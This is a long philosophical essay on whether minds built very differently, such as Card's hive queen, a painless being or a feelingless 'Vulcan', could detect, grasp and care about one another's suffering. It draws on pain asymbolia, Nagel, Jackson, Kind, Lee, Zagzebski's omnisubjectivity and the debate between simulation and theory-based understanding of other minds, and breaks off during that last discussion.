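# Whether Minds Built Very Differently Can Understand and Value Each Other's Suffering

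## The question and the distinctions it needs

People usually recognise suffering in others through what they share, such as similar bodies, facial expressions and remembered experiences. Philosophers of mind and moral philosophers ask how far this recognition can extend when there is less in common. A mind might have senses that humans lack, feel no bodily pain, have no feelings at all, or consist of many members thinking as one. Could such a mind know that a human is suffering? Could it understand what the suffering is like, and care about it for its own sake? The same questions apply to humans faced with the suffering of a mind unlike theirs. Studies of people and animals provide some evidence, but people and animals probably differ from one another far less than minds in general could. For larger differences, philosophers rely on thought experiments, including a few good ones from fiction.

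One of them is the hive queen in Orson Scott Card's novel *Ender's Game* (1985). Humans have twice fought off an insect-like species, the "buggers" ("formics" in later books), whose queen moves every body in her hive by thought. Humanity then sends a fleet to the buggers' home world. Its commander, a boy named Ender Wiggin, destroys the planet, believing he is playing a training simulation. Years later he finds the pupa of a surviving queen, who communicates with him mind to mind. According to the study guide SparkNotes, she tells him that the buggers had not known humans were thinking beings, and that they did not attack again once they realised it. The buggers had assumed that humans did not think because humans cannot share one another's thoughts.

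The mistake makes sense from the queen's point of view. Heidkamp's *Responses to the Alien Mother in Post-Maternal Cultures* (1996) quotes Ender's description of the hive as "a single person" whose members are each "like a hand or a foot", and an officer's conclusion that for the buggers "only queen-killing, really, is murder". These are guesses that humans make in wartime. A second study guide, LitCharts' *Ender’s Game*, builds on them and suggests that the queen may not have realised she was killing anyone, because taking an individual life had no place in her existence. The queen herself says only that her kind had not recognised humans as thinking beings. Ender also learns, according to LitCharts, that the buggers loved their young even without a concept of individuality, and that they had tried and failed to make peace.

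Card's hive is an imperfect example of a collective mind, if that means a single agent or subject of experience made up of many members that could each act or feel alone. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *hive minds* entry points out that Card puts the intelligence in the queens, whose workers are otherwise mindless extensions of their will. In a later novel, *Xenocide*, the queen instead tells Ender that she and the workers "make one person out of all". It is hard to say what would make a collective one mind, but the story is useful without an answer.

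### Detecting, predicting, grasping, caring

"Understanding" another's suffering can mean several different things. A mind can detect that another is in a bad state. It can predict what the other will do because of that state. It can grasp what the state is like for the one who is in it. It can also feel concern, wanting the suffering to end for the other's sake and not only as a means to something else. The queen failed at detection, though her hive presumably had some skill at predicting humans, since it fought two wars against them.

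One can easily have some of these without the rest. A hiker who comes across an unfamiliar animal shrieking in a trap can detect that it is in trouble without being able to predict whether it will bite, freeze or drag itself away.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy* entry has an example that comes close to prediction without any grasp of what a mental state is like. Someone concludes that a woman is sad because she has been diagnosed with depression and he knows how depression generally affects people. The same knowledge would let him predict that she will sleep badly and turn down invitations. He doesn't need to know what her sadness feels like to do any of this, and the entry gives this as a reason to doubt that "cognitive empathy" is a good name for this kind of knowledge.

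A person can understand another's suffering without being concerned about it. A familiar example is *Schadenfreude*, pleasure in another's misfortune. A runner who lost last year's final by a single stride knows very well what this year's loser feels, and may enjoy the loser's disappointment more because of that knowledge.

The order is partly a convenience, because concern does not have to wait for the rest. A passer-by may call an ambulance for a stranger having a seizure without knowing what a seizure is like or what the stranger will do next. Some philosophers hold that a detached recognition of someone's need can be enough for concern. Card's story relies on this possibility. The buggers stop attacking as soon as they detect minds in humans, and the book Ender later writes from the queen's memories is full of their sorrow. This change does not require the queen to understand what death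 is like for a creature with only one body. The novel assumes that understanding brings concern, but whether it does in real minds is a separate question.

### Ways for a mind to be different

A mind's cognitive architecture is the way it is organised: what parts it has, what information passes between them, and what drives its behaviour. Even two people who disagree about everything have much the same architecture. Four differences from human architecture matter most to questions about suffering.

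- A mind may have other senses, as a bat does when it finds its way by echo.
- It may have no bodily pain. This happens among humans too: Gerrans (2024), in *Pain suffering and the self*, cites a woman insensitive to pain who often smelled her own flesh burning before she noticed an injury.
- It may have no feelings at all. Philosophers call an imagined being of this sort a Vulcan: it is conscious and has goals, but never feels pleasure, pain or emotion.
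- It may have many members in place of one, like the hive.

These departures threaten different achievements. Unfamiliar senses mainly make it harder to grasp what a state is like, and a lack of bodily pain does the same for one large class of states. A lack of all feeling does this too, but it also puts concern in doubt, since it is unclear what would move such a being to want anything for another's sake. A mind of many members could have every human sense and feeling and still miss, as the queen did, that a body on its own can be someone.

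### Pain and suffering

Suffering here means a state that feels bad to the one who is in it. *Functionally Effective Conscious AI Without Suffering* (Agarwal and Edelman, 2020) uses a stricter definition from the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, in which suffering is a conscious state that we do not want to experience if we have any choice. The paper emphasises that the sufferer cannot end the state by wishing it away. This definition is closer to ordinary speech, because a sour taste that one can spit out feels bad but is hardly suffering. However, Metzinger's account also ties suffering to a loss of control and to the way a mind represents itself, and a very different mind might lack those features or have them in a form we could not recognise. The wider definition assumes less about the sufferer, but it counts trivial discomforts as very slight suffering.

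Pain commonly causes suffering, but some people with brain damage feel pain without suffering from it. In pain asymbolia, a rare condition that follows damage to the posterior insula (the rear part of a region of cortex folded deep into the side of the brain), patients report pain, often intense, but do not mind it. Gerrans describes six such patients who had no primary loss of sensation. They did not pull away from painful stimuli anywhere on the body, and their emotional reactions were absent or inappropriate. They reacted no more to threatening gestures than to painful stimuli, and five of them also ignored verbal threats. They seemed unconcerned about their lack of reaction and unable to learn to protect themselves. In a classic case that Schilder and Stengel reported, examiners pricked and pinched a woman and struck her with hard objects, but she never pulled her arm back forcefully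 or tried to get away.

Researchers disagree about what patients with asymbolia have lost. One explanation is that they still feel the sensation of pain but no longer respond to it emotionally. The philosopher Colin Klein argues instead that the pain no longer feels like their own. He compares asymbolia to depersonalization, a state of detachment from oneself. One person with depersonalization described a pain as feeling like somebody else's. Gerrans favours Klein's explanation but finds an anatomical problem with it. The best accounts of depersonalization attribute it to underactivity in the front part of the insula, which researchers link to distress, whereas asymbolia follows damage to the rear part, which handles an earlier stage of bodily processing. The location of this damage is also a problem for the lost-emotion explanation. Gerrans proposes that the brain models the self at several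 levels, from basic bodily regulation up to emotion and autobiography, and that the two conditions arise at different levels.

The dispute affects what asymbolia can teach us about strange minds. If Klein is right, a pain has to feel like *mine* before I suffer from it, and we would then have to ask whose pain it is when a collective has many bodies. But either explanation supports the basic distinction between pain and suffering. Somebody who thinks that pain is unpleasant by definition can reply that these patients do not feel pain, only a sensation that used to come with it. This reply just renames the state, which the patients themselves identify as pain and which still does not feel bad to them. The evidence is also limited, because asymbolia is rare and the claim that these patients still feel pain rests on their word.

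Other cases also suggest that the sensation of pain can be separated from the distress it usually causes. Surgeons have used lobotomy as a last resort for chronic pain, cutting the connection between the prefrontal cortex and the circuit that researchers associate with distress. Gerrans reports that the pain did not trouble these patients, although they described its intensity and kind as unchanged, and their automatic reactions to a harmful stimulus were intact or even exaggerated. Low doses of morphine act most strongly on the regions that researchers associate with the unpleasantness of pain. But Gerrans warns against concluding that the brain has separate, self-contained modules for sensation and distress, since the two depend on each other in most circumstances.

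The lobotomy patients show that people can flinch without suffering. People can also suffer without being injured. Grief damages no tissue, and people who cannot feel pain still become distressed at pictures of injured bodies. An alien observer who had learned only that humans suffer when something injures them and they recoil would wrongly attribute suffering to the lobotomy patients and overlook it in people who are grieving.

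### Sympathy, empathy and concern

The words for feeling with others have changed over three centuries. David Hume used "sympathy" for the way one person's feelings produce similar feelings in another, and wrote that "the minds of men are mirrors to one another". Adam Smith used the word more broadly, for recreating another person's whole perspective by imagining oneself in his situation.

"Empathy" entered English in 1909, when the psychologist Edward Titchener coined it to translate the German *Einfühlung* ("feeling into"), with Theodor Lipps's work in mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lipps took *Einfühlung* from German aesthetics, where it explained why a sunset strikes a viewer as beautiful without any reasoning, and used it to explain how people know other minds. On his account, an observer instinctively imitates an angry face inwardly, without noticing, and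 therefore sees the anger *in* the face. This account is clearly limited when the other has no face, or has one that human muscles could not copy.

Psychologists later stretched the word a long way. Stotland's definition of 1969 took in any emotional reaction to another's emotion, so that gloating counted as empathy. Narrower terms do better:

- Affective sharing is coming to feel something like what another feels, because the other feels it.
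- Perspective-taking is working out how things seem to another, with or without feeling anything oneself.
- Concern is the wish, already described, that the other's suffering should end for the other's sake. Psychologists often call a feeling of this kind "sympathy", which is not what Hume meant by the word.

Two other states, emotional contagion and personal distress, are easy to confuse with these. A newborn who cries on hearing another newborn cry has caught a feeling, but probably cannot yet tell itself apart from the other baby. Psychologists call this emotional contagion and reserve "empathy" for cases where one knows whose feeling one is responding to. In personal distress, someone else's misery makes me feel bad, and I want my own feeling to stop. Helpers can share so much of another's anguish that they become distressed in this way and have no attention left for the person they came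 to help.

The boundaries between these reactions are not sharp. The psychologist Martin Hoffman counts it as empathy when an adult feels sad watching a child who is playing happily and does not know it is seriously ill. The adult's feeling fits the child's situation rather than its mood, so it falls outside affective sharing as defined here. It looks more like perspective-taking, in which the adult imagines how the child would feel if it knew. People also often have several of these reactions together. A guest at a child's funeral may catch the sadness in the room, imagine what the parents are going through, feel sorry for them, and worry about the work he is missing, all within a few minutes.

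Affective sharing and perspective-taking are both ways to understand what another's state is like, and perspective-taking can also be used to predict behaviour. Neither amounts to concern, and a mind that cannot do one might still be able to do the other.

### Moral patients and moral agents

A moral patient is a being whose interests count morally in their own right. A moral agent is a being that can act for moral reasons and bear responsibility for what it does. Most adult humans are both, while a newborn is a patient and not yet an agent.

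In Card's novel, the humans killed in the buggers' attacks were moral patients all along, whatever the queen believed. Her ignorance affects how much she is to blame as an agent. Something similar is true of Ender, who knew that the buggers were intelligent but not that he was killing them, and who still blames himself.

The workers are the harder case. If they are mindless extensions of the queen, a worker's death wrongs nobody except perhaps her, and she may have thought of human deaths in the same way. If a worker can feel anything independently of the queen, then every queen who sends workers to die in battle has moral patients in her own hive, and she may be no better at recognizing them as such than she was at recognizing humans.

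## Whether one can know what a suffering is like without having felt it

A mind very unlike ours could learn a good deal about human suffering by watching humans. It could learn which injuries make them scream and how long the screaming usually lasts. Grasping what the suffering is like seems harder, and there is a short argument that it would be impossible:

1. To understand another's suffering, one must know what it is like.
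2. One can know what an experience is like only by having had that experience, or one close to it.
3. A mind with a very different architecture has had no experience close enough to the sufferer's.

Therefore, such a mind cannot understand the suffering. If the argument works, humans cannot understand the suffering of a very different mind either. Most of the philosophical debate concerns the second premise.

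### Bats, Mary and the limits of imagination

The best-known support for premise 2 is Thomas Nagel's essay "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?" (1974). Bats are mammals and almost certainly have experiences, but they find their way by echolocation, which humans lack. Nagel tries to imagine having webbed arms, catching insects in his mouth and hanging upside down in an attic all day. This tells him only how *he* would find such a life, not how the bat finds it. He can draw only on his own experience, and he thinks that adding to it or subtracting from it cannot produce a bat's.

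Amy Kind (2021) points out in *Bridging the Divide* that people often remember Nagel's essay as more pessimistic than it is. Nagel did think that the problem arises between some humans, and that he could not know what experience is like for a person deaf and blind from birth. But he also wrote that people can often take up another's point of view, though they succeed less the more the other differs from them. In a much later commentary, he objects that another writer "seriously misrepresents" him as thinking that a bat's experience is completely unknowable to us.

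A second thought experiment comes from the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room, where she has learned every physical fact from black-and-white books and television. When she leaves and sees colour for the first time, she seems to learn what it is like to see red. Jackson used the story to argue against physicalism, the view that everything is physical, but one can adapt it to suffering. In this version, Mary knows everything about burns and nerves but has never felt pain. (People born unable to feel pain are the nearest real cases.) It is hard to believe that her first touch of a hot stove would feel just as she expected.

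Philosophers disagree about what Mary gains when she leaves the room. Linda Zagzebski notes in *Omnisubjectivity* that everyone accepts that Mary's mental state changes, but she doubts that we have to describe the change as new knowledge. If it isn't, the story gives premise 2 little support. Even if it is, Mary's case shows at most that studying physical facts is not enough to know what an experience is like. Premise 2 also rules out knowing this through imagination, which needs a separate argument.

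The philosopher Colin McGinn, in *Imagination, Knowledge, and Other Minds*, claims that we resort to imagination because we have no direct acquaintance with other minds, and that imagination starts from our acquaintance with ourselves and "cannot radically transcend that basis". He thinks the main obstacle to imagining being a bat is that we do not grasp how its memory, its emotions and the range of things it knows fit together. We still could not imagine it, he says, even if the bat's sonar turned out to feel much like sight or hearing. He compares this to Descartes's example of a thousand-sided figure. We can picture a side, but we cannot picture a figure with exactly a thousand of them.

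If McGinn is right, a mind could have had every feeling that a human has and still fail to imagine a human life, because it combines those feelings differently. This is a serious worry about collective minds, but McGinn's own example partly counts against him. Nobody can picture a thousand-sided figure, yet geometers understand it completely and can calculate its angles. McGinn admits that we grasp this concept intellectually but denies, with little argument, that we can understand alien minds the same way. He also allows that we can imagine some parts of a bat's mental life, and pain might be one of them.

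### Building up from what one has felt

Kind agrees that imagination reworks past experience, but thinks that philosophers underestimate how far beyond that experience it can reach. In what she calls imaginative scaffolding, a person combines and alters experiences she has had to imagine one she hasn't. In an article for The Philosophers' Magazine, Kind gives the example of someone without children who has loved a partner, a sibling and a pet. None of these loves is as intense or all-consuming as a parent's, but a skilled imaginer might use them to imagine what parental love feels like. Kind emphasises that this takes skill, so most people's failure to do it wouldn't show that it is impossible, just as most people's inability to do what an acrobat does doesn't show that no human body can.

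Kind's most striking example is Temple Grandin, an animal scientist who designs equipment for handling cattle. Grandin trained herself to take a cow's view of her designs and says that she can imagine exactly what a cow will feel in unfamiliar surroundings. The cattle react to the equipment as she expects, and Kind treats this as evidence that Grandin imagined their view correctly. But it is better evidence that she can predict their behavior, since someone who had only learned which sights make cattle stop walking could design the same equipment without knowing how the fear feels. Parenthood offers a better test, because someone who imagines having a child may later have one and compare the experience with what they imagined. A mind that can never have the other's experience cannot make that comparison.

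Kind's case is stronger for differences between humans. Many people believe that nobody can imagine being a bereaved parent, a survivor of sexual assault or a victim of racism without having been one. Kind replies that we value novels and memoirs partly because they give readers some access to such lives. But a reader can feel enlightened by a memoir and be mistaken. I find her example from the philosopher George Yancy more persuasive. He says that white Americans can't or don't empathise with Black people, while Black people have had to learn how white people think. The difference in experience is the same in both directions, so it can't fully explain why understanding goes mostly one way, and need and attention evidently matter too.

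Kind draws two distinctions that weaken the original argument. She separates what is impossible from what is extraordinarily difficult, and much of the pessimism she discusses supports only the claim of difficulty. She also separates knowledge, which one either has or lacks, from understanding, which comes in degrees, so someone might understand a grief deeply without understanding all of it. In *Bridging the Divide*, she allows that some perspectives may be out of reach in principle. Her aim is to stop people from treating other humans' experiences as if they were as inaccessible as those of Nagel's bats.

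### What structure can convey about a burn

At the end of the bat essay, Nagel proposed an "objective phenomenology" that would describe, without relying on imagination, at least part of what an experience is like in terms that beings incapable of having it could understand. He expected it to leave something out. For decades, few philosophers developed the idea. In *Objective Phenomenology*, the philosopher Andrew Y. Lee argues that a limited version is possible, because experiences have structure, which can be understood from any point of view.

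Lee defines a structural fact as a fact about how an experience is organised that doesn't mention any particular quality, such as redness. For example, one experience may be part of another, or twice as great along some dimension. Human colour experience varies in hue, saturation and brightness, so one can model it as a three-dimensional space. If we learned that some alien experience needs seven dimensions, we would know that it can vary in more ways than colour does. This is a fact about what the experience is like, even though we would not know how it feels.

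Lee argues that understanding a structural fact takes only two kinds of concept. The first is the concept of experience itself, which any conscious being has the experiences needed to form. The second includes concepts such as number, part and magnitude, which apply to physical objects as well as to feelings and take no special experience to acquire. Mathematicians, for example, understand trillion-dimensional spaces, though probably no human experience has that many dimensions. So a conscious being that is intelligent enough could understand the structure of any experience. Lee doesn't extend this conclusion to beings without experience, a group in which some philosophers include machines.

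Lee rejects the objection that structure is too thin to count as what an experience is *like*. He argues that we learn from physics mostly about the structure of the physical world, yet nobody concludes that we have learned hardly any physical facts. He grants that structure is never the full description.

Suppose a human has grabbed a hot pan and tries to describe the pain to an intelligent being that senses magnetic fields and has never felt pain. How much of what the burn feels like could the human convey?

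The onset is easy to convey. The pain went from nothing to nearly its worst in under a second, then settled into a duller ache that lasted all evening. The being's magnetic sensations can also change suddenly or gradually, so it can understand this. It can understand intensity too, if the human says that the burn hurt twice as much as last week's scald. Urgency is harder to convey. Part of it is that the pain crowded everything else out of the human's attention, and the being can understand one part of an experience displacing the others. The rest is pressure to act, to get the hand under cold water immediately, which involves wanting the pain to stop. Wanting is not purely structural in Lee's sense, but any being that has ever wanted anything has a starting point for understanding it.

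The human's description does not convey the burning quality, or whatever else would distinguish this pain from a cramp that rose and fell in the same pattern. That loss may matter less than whether the description conveys the *badness* of the burn. Lee lists painfulness alongside redness among the qualities that structure omits. He also gives the claim that pleasure and pain have the same structure as an example of a partly structural claim. If that claim is true, everything the human said about onset and intensity would describe a burst of pleasure equally well. The being could tell that the human was describing suffering only from the wish that the feeling would stop.

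A being that has never felt pain might still learn that a burned person wants the burn to end. Whether that is enough to understand the suffering depends on how the wish is related to the badness. Perhaps for a state to feel bad is just for its subject to want it to end, in which case the being has understood the most important thing about the burn. Or perhaps we want a burn to end because it feels bad, in which case the being has learned an effect of the badness but not what the badness is. Patients with pain asymbolia, who feel pain but do not mind it, don't settle the question, because they seem to have lost both the badness and the wish. The second view seems closer to ordinary experience, since someone asked why he wants a pain to stop will say that it hurts and think he has given a reason.

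Even on the second view, the being may be able to form some idea of what the burn is like. Lee thinks that people can form ideas of experiences they have never had by combining ones they have. For example, someone who has seen red and heard a trumpet, but never both at once, might imagine them together. If the being has ever felt sick or frightened, it can try combining the badness of that state with the onset, intensity and urgency of the burn. The result would be much closer to a burn than a description alone, though not the same.

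All of this assumes that the human can talk to the being. Lee distinguishes understanding a fact from knowing whether it is true. For example, we understand what it would be for the universe to contain a prime number of electrons, though we may never find out whether it does. Similarly, we might understand a description of the structure of a strange mind's experience without being able to find out whether it is true. Lee argues that we could know every physical fact about a creature, and know that it is conscious, without being able to deduce whether its experiences vary along one dimension or ten. We would have to infer this, like how its experiences feel, from its behaviour and from general principles connecting bodies to experiences. So objective phenomenology does more to show that we *could* grasp an alien's suffering than to establish what that suffering is.

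### How close is close enough?

Whether premise 3 is true depends on what "close" means. If it means nearly the same in every respect, a mind with a different architecture probably has had nothing close to a human burn. But on this reading premise 2 is too strict. David Hume thought that someone who had seen every shade of blue except one could form an idea of the missing shade. Similarly, a person who has had many small burns can probably form some idea of a bad one. More distant cases are less certain, but few people would say that a man who has had toothache and broken ribs has no idea at all what a burn is like.

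If "close" instead means only sharing the features that matter most, such as feeling bad and being hard to escape, premise 2 is much more plausible. But premise 3 is then doubtful, because a creature with echolocation, or one with no bodily pain, may still feel fear or distress. The argument is convincing only if we read "close" loosely in premise 2 and strictly in premise 3.

A Vulcan, which has no feelings at all, is the exception. Nothing has ever felt bad to it, so it has no experience from which to work out what suffering is like, and premise 3 is true of it on either reading. For other minds, a difference in architecture isn't enough to show whether premise 3 is true, because we would need to know whether anything feels bad to them.

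### Whether judging badness requires feeling it

Some kinds of understanding don't seem to require having felt the pain. A doctor who has never had a kidney stone can learn that patients who have had both a stone and a broken arm usually find the stone worse, that patients with a stone cannot lie still, and what risks they would accept to end the pain. She can then decide, correctly, that a patient with a stone needs morphine before a patient with a broken arm. She knows how bad the pain is, at least in the sense that matters for her decision. Premise 1 still seems natural because we say "you don't understand" to people who have not been through what we have.

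A defender of premise 1 might reply that the doctor is relying on her own pains. She once broke an arm, so "worse than a broken arm" means something to her. A Vulcan doctor who memorised the same ranking would know that one pain is worse than another, but not why either is worth preventing. I think this reply shows that the Vulcan's understanding is incomplete, but not that his ranking is wrong or that he would treat the patients in the wrong order.

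Someone who lacks the feeling and depends on reports and rankings may also overlook a patient who cannot speak, or a kind of suffering that nobody has thought to report. But having had a similar experience can mislead too. A person who gets mild headaches may be sure that she understands migraine and stop listening to the person who has it. Kind discusses two philosophers, Laurence Thomas and Iris Marion Young, who worry about this overconfidence. Young recommends assuming from the start that one cannot see things from the other's perspective, because one will then listen better. Kind thinks we don't have to choose between listening and imagining, since what people tell us can guide what we imagine. Her advice seems right for very different minds as well, provided that they can communicate.

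Premise 1 is easier to defend as a claim about only the fullest kind of understanding. Zagzebski assumes that someone who "gets" what another person feels understands that person more deeply than someone who merely knows that she is frustrated. If Premise 1 is limited to this deeper understanding, the original argument shows at most that a very different mind's understanding would be incomplete.

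### Can a God who does not suffer know suffering?

Judaism, Christianity and Islam traditionally teach that God knows everything. Many of their theologians have also held that God is impassible, meaning that nothing outside God can affect him or make him suffer. These doctrines contradict each other if premise 2 is true, because a God who knows everything must know what a burn is like, which premise 2 rules out for a God who has never suffered. A believer therefore has to give up impassibility, reject premise 2, or deny that knowing everything includes knowing how a burn feels.

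Zagzebski argues that an omniscient God must have a property she calls omnisubjectivity, a perfect and complete grasp of every conscious being's experience from that being's own point of view. Her 2008 paper supports this with the case of Mary, in whom something changes when she first sees colour. God must know what that change is, and Zagzebski thinks one can tell such states apart only by having them, at least in imagination. So she accepts something close to premise 2, but allows imagination to substitute for the original experience.

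She makes the same argument about the word "I", with an example from the philosopher John Perry. A shopper follows a trail of spilled sugar, or sees someone in a mirror making a mess, and then realises that the sugar is coming from her own cart. Other people can know that *she* is making a mess, but only she can think "*I* am making a mess" about herself, and only this thought makes her stop and clean up. God must know what that realisation is like for her. In *Omnisubjectivity*, Zagzebski (2023) says that God is present in a person's pain and grasps it the way that person does, and that the same is true of animals.

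To explain how God could do this without being the sufferer, Zagzebski has favoured the model of human empathy. She borrows a case from Julinna Oxley, whose friend's mother has died. The friend had a difficult relationship with her mother, while Oxley has a good relationship with her own. To empathise, Oxley must imagine her friend's grief, with its anger and guilt, rather than the grief she would feel at losing her own mother. Meanwhile, she remains aware that she is Oxley and that her feeling is a copy. The Diversity Reading List's *Zagzebski, Linda. Omnisubjectivity* explains that this awareness lets God empathise perfectly with every creature without mistaking himself for any of them.

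Zagzebski recognises a problem with the model, which is that human empathy works by copying, while she holds that God knows things directly, without copies. In *Divine Consciousness of Human Consciousness*, Zagzebski (2025) considers whether empathy without copying would still be empathy. Another philosopher, Tasia Scrutton, suggested to her that one person's feeling can sometimes pass directly to another. Zagzebski sees a disadvantage in applying this to God, because a creature's feeling would then *cause* God to feel something and make him a passive recipient, which impassibility rules out. She also considers a model in which God perceives our minds, as if overhearing our thoughts. That may work for thoughts in words, but it is a poor model for grasping somebody's agony as they do.

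None of Zagzebski's models fully satisfies her, and she now tentatively favours a more radical view, that God is a co-subject of every conscious state. When a woman burns her hand, both she and God are subjects of the experience. Zagzebski calls this a form of panentheism, the belief that the world exists within God. It explains how God could know the burn directly. If the burn feels bad to God, then God suffers, at least in the broad sense of the word. If it doesn't, God is somewhat like an asymbolia patient, aware of the pain without minding it, and has missed the suffering. I can't see how a perfect grasp of suffering avoids both results.

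Empathy only partly avoids this problem. Oxley can share her friend's grief and still know that her own mother is alive, which probably makes the grief easier to bear. But the more that knowledge comforts her, the less her grief resembles her friend's. Despair raises the same difficulty for God. Renz, in *Omnisubjectivity*, a review of Zagzebski's book, uses an addict's hopelessness as an example of what God would know from the inside. Part of that hopelessness is seeing no way out, but an omniscient God always knows whether there is one. Little (2026), in another review, also titled *Omnisubjectivity*, asks more generally whether God knows her joy as she experiences it "in all of my creaturely constraints". Zagzebski's answer is yes. For despair, this would require God to grasp perfectly what it is like not to know something that he knows.

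Other critics question whether omnisubjectivity is possible or traditional. *On Omnisubjectivity* raises the objection that if subjective states do not reduce to objective ones, perhaps nobody could have a perfect first-person grasp of all of them. Such a grasp might be impossible, like changing the past, and omniscience cannot require the impossible. Hasker (2025), in *Omnisubjectivity*, finds it surprising that anyone would propose an essential attribute of the Christian God that the early Church Fathers did not know about. That is a reason to doubt that the doctrine is orthodox, but a weak reason to think it false.

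An older Christian reply is that God suffered as a man when Jesus was crucified. This would give God first-hand knowledge of the pain in one human life, but not of the pain of childbirth or of whatever a bat feels when it is hurt. Zagzebski does not rely on this reply. She says in *Divine subjectivity and intersubjectivity* that God the Son has the same subjective states before, during and after his life on earth, so he did not need the crucifixion to find out what pain is like.

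The objection with the widest consequences comes from Zagzebski's own view of the self. She argues in the 2025 paper that a conscious state includes its subject, and that each subject is unique in a way no general description can capture. What it is like for me to taste chocolate therefore differs from what it is like for you, even if the taste is identical. She had already noted in 2008 that if such states cannot be shared, nobody but Mary can grasp exactly what Mary's are like, and God is not omniscient. Making God a co-subject is one way to avoid that conclusion. Her main evidence for uniqueness is that our experience of other people far exceeds any description we can give of them, which may only mean that people are complicated. But if she is right, no human has ever perfectly grasped another human's pain, not even a twin's, and it would be unreasonable to expect a perfect grasp from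 a very different mind.

A believer who wants to keep believing that God is impassible can instead deny that God needs to know how suffering feels. *On Omnisubjectivity* allows for this by distinguishing knowing every true proposition, including first-person ones, from grasping every perspective and from grasping how experiences feel. But Lee counts "pain feels like *that*" as a fact, and if it is one, a God who has never felt anything like pain seems not to know it. He could still know how intense every burn is, how long it will last, how desperately its victim wants it to stop, and which of two victims is worse off.

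## Two ways of understanding another mind: simulating it and modelling it from outside

A God who knew the facts about every burn but had never suffered would understand burns from the outside. People sometimes understand one another this way too. Suppose a woman slips on an icy pavement and lands on her wrist. One passer-by winces, imagines the jolt and the fear that something is broken, and concludes that she feels something like that. Another, a paramedic who has treated hundreds of broken wrists, notices that she is pale and cradling her arm. Without imagining how she feels, he concludes that she is in severe pain.

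The first passer-by simulated her by putting his own mind into a state like hers and seeing what followed. The paramedic used an outside model, which predicts another mind from evidence and general knowledge. Most people probably mix the two without noticing. The difference becomes important when minds are unlike, because a simulation's accuracy depends on how similar the two minds are.

### Using one's own mind as the model

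Philosophers and psychologists use the word "mindreading" for the everyday ability to work out what others think and feel. Robert Gordon and Jane Heal proposed in 1986 that people do this mainly by simulation, and Alvin Goldman later became the theory's most prominent defender. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) illustrates the theory with a chess player who wants to guess her opponent's next move:

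1. She takes in the opponent's situation, including what he seems to believe and want.
2. She feeds these beliefs and goals into her own decision-making as if they were hers, but without acting on the result.
3. She sees which move she would choose.
4. She attributes that choice to her opponent.

We simulate feelings in much the same way, except that the result is an emotional reaction instead of a decision. The method is attractive because it requires little knowledge. The entry explains that we don't need a store of information about what makes people tick, because "we just do the ticking for them". A child who couldn't state any general truth about fear can still imagine being lost in a shop.

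Philosophers disagree about what counts as simulation, and the disagreement affects which minds could simulate a human. Goldman proposed that one mental state simulates another if it resembles the other in significant respects and if part of its function is to do so. Susan Hurley objected that this definition is too broad. Someone with a vast knowledge of vision might construct a mental image of a banana by reasoning alone, and her image would resemble what a person looking at a banana sees, but she would have derived it from a theory. Hurley thought that a simulator must reuse the kind of mechanism that produced the original state, as most of us reuse our visual system when we picture something. Goldman replied that reuse isn't enough, since someone who pictures the Golden Gate Bridge reuses the visual system but is not simulating a person who sees a banana.

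One natural solution is to require both resemblance and reuse. A Vulcan then can't simulate a burn at all, because it has no mechanism for feeling bad to reuse. A creature that lacks bodily pain but knows fear could simulate part of the burn. Hurley's reasoner is implausible as a human, but a very different mind might produce copies of human states in that way.

Simulation can go wrong at the first step or the second. At the first step, the simulator may leave in some of her own traits. Adults and children both tend to assume that others know what they know, which psychologists call the curse of knowledge. Similarly, a man who is terrified of needles may greatly overestimate how distressing a regular blood donor finds them. Goldman therefore says that simulators often have to "quarantine" their own peculiar beliefs and desires. *Under Influence* (2016) argues that simulation would also lead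 people to mistake another's beliefs for their own. Some people feel pain when they see someone injured, and *Feeling the pain of others is associated with self-other confusion* (Derbyshire, Osborn and Brown, 2013) links this to confusing oneself with others and to having had pain before.

Quarantine doesn't prevent errors at the second step. If the other person would react differently from the simulator to the same situation, the simulator can get every belief and desire right and still arrive at the wrong feeling. Some of the misreading between autistic and non-autistic people may happen this way. The simulator can't notice the error from the simulation alone, because the result feels as natural as any other. If the queen in *Ender's Game* had tried to simulate a human soldier's death, she would have imagined losing one body among many and found that it hardly mattered.

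### Modelling a mind from outside

The paramedic's method has steps too. He gathers evidence, such as the woman's pallor and the way she holds her arm. He classifies this as pain rather than embarrassment or cold. He applies general knowledge, for example that people with this injury are usually in severe pain and that moving the wrist makes it worse. Then he predicts that she will cry out if someone pulls her up by that hand. If she gets up and waves cheerfully, he can revise his view of her condition, or his general beliefs about wrist injuries.

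To model another mind's suffering from outside, a mind needs data, concepts and some way to measure how intense the suffering is. The data can be its own observations or other people's reports, but there must be enough to generalise from. Even excellent data may be useless without the right concepts. For example, a mind that recorded every sound humans make, but had no concept of a state that feels bad, might classify screaming as a kind of singing.

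Intensity is the hardest of the three. People can rate their pain from 0 to 10, but one person's 7 may be another's 4. Pain researchers often calibrate the scale for each volunteer by giving shocks of different strengths and noting which ones they rate mild, medium or severe. This shows what a 7 means for that volunteer, but not whether it feels as bad as someone else's 7. Researchers can also ask what people would give up to end a pain, but a rich person will pay more than a poor one to end the same toothache, so these answers need interpreting too.

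The philosopher Karsten Stueber argues that modelling a mind from outside can't be enough to understand it. In her review of his book *Rediscovering Empathy*, Levin explains that he distinguishes two kinds of empathy. "Basic" empathy is the almost perceptual recognition of anger or pain in a face. "Reenactive" empathy is putting oneself in another person's place to understand her reasons, and Stueber considers it essential. We can use rules of logic to work out what follows from a person's beliefs, but not which of them she will treat as relevant. Suppose the woman on the ice refuses an ambulance. She may be worried about the cost, late for work, or ashamed because people are staring. Stueber thinks we can find out which of these counts for her only by imagining her situation and using our own sense of what matters in it.

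Levin replies that if reenactment gives accurate predictions, there must be regularities in what people with certain values and interests find relevant. An outside observer could learn these, at least in principle. She concludes that reenactment is useful but not indispensable. This seems right, though learning the regularities could take a very long time. Stueber's argument also supports simulation less when the minds are very different, because their sense of what matters is one of the things most likely to differ.

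Modelling a mind from outside produces its own mistakes, and the psychologist Rebecca Saxe thinks these show which method people use. *Against simulation* (Saxe, 2005) begins with an inner tube that shoots off the end of a spiral waterslide. Many people predict that the tube will keep curving through the air, because they hold a false theory of motion. Someone who instead sent a tiny tube down a scale model of the slide might make careless errors, but these would fall on both sides of the right answer. Errors that all go in one direction therefore suggest that people are using a theory rather than a simulation.

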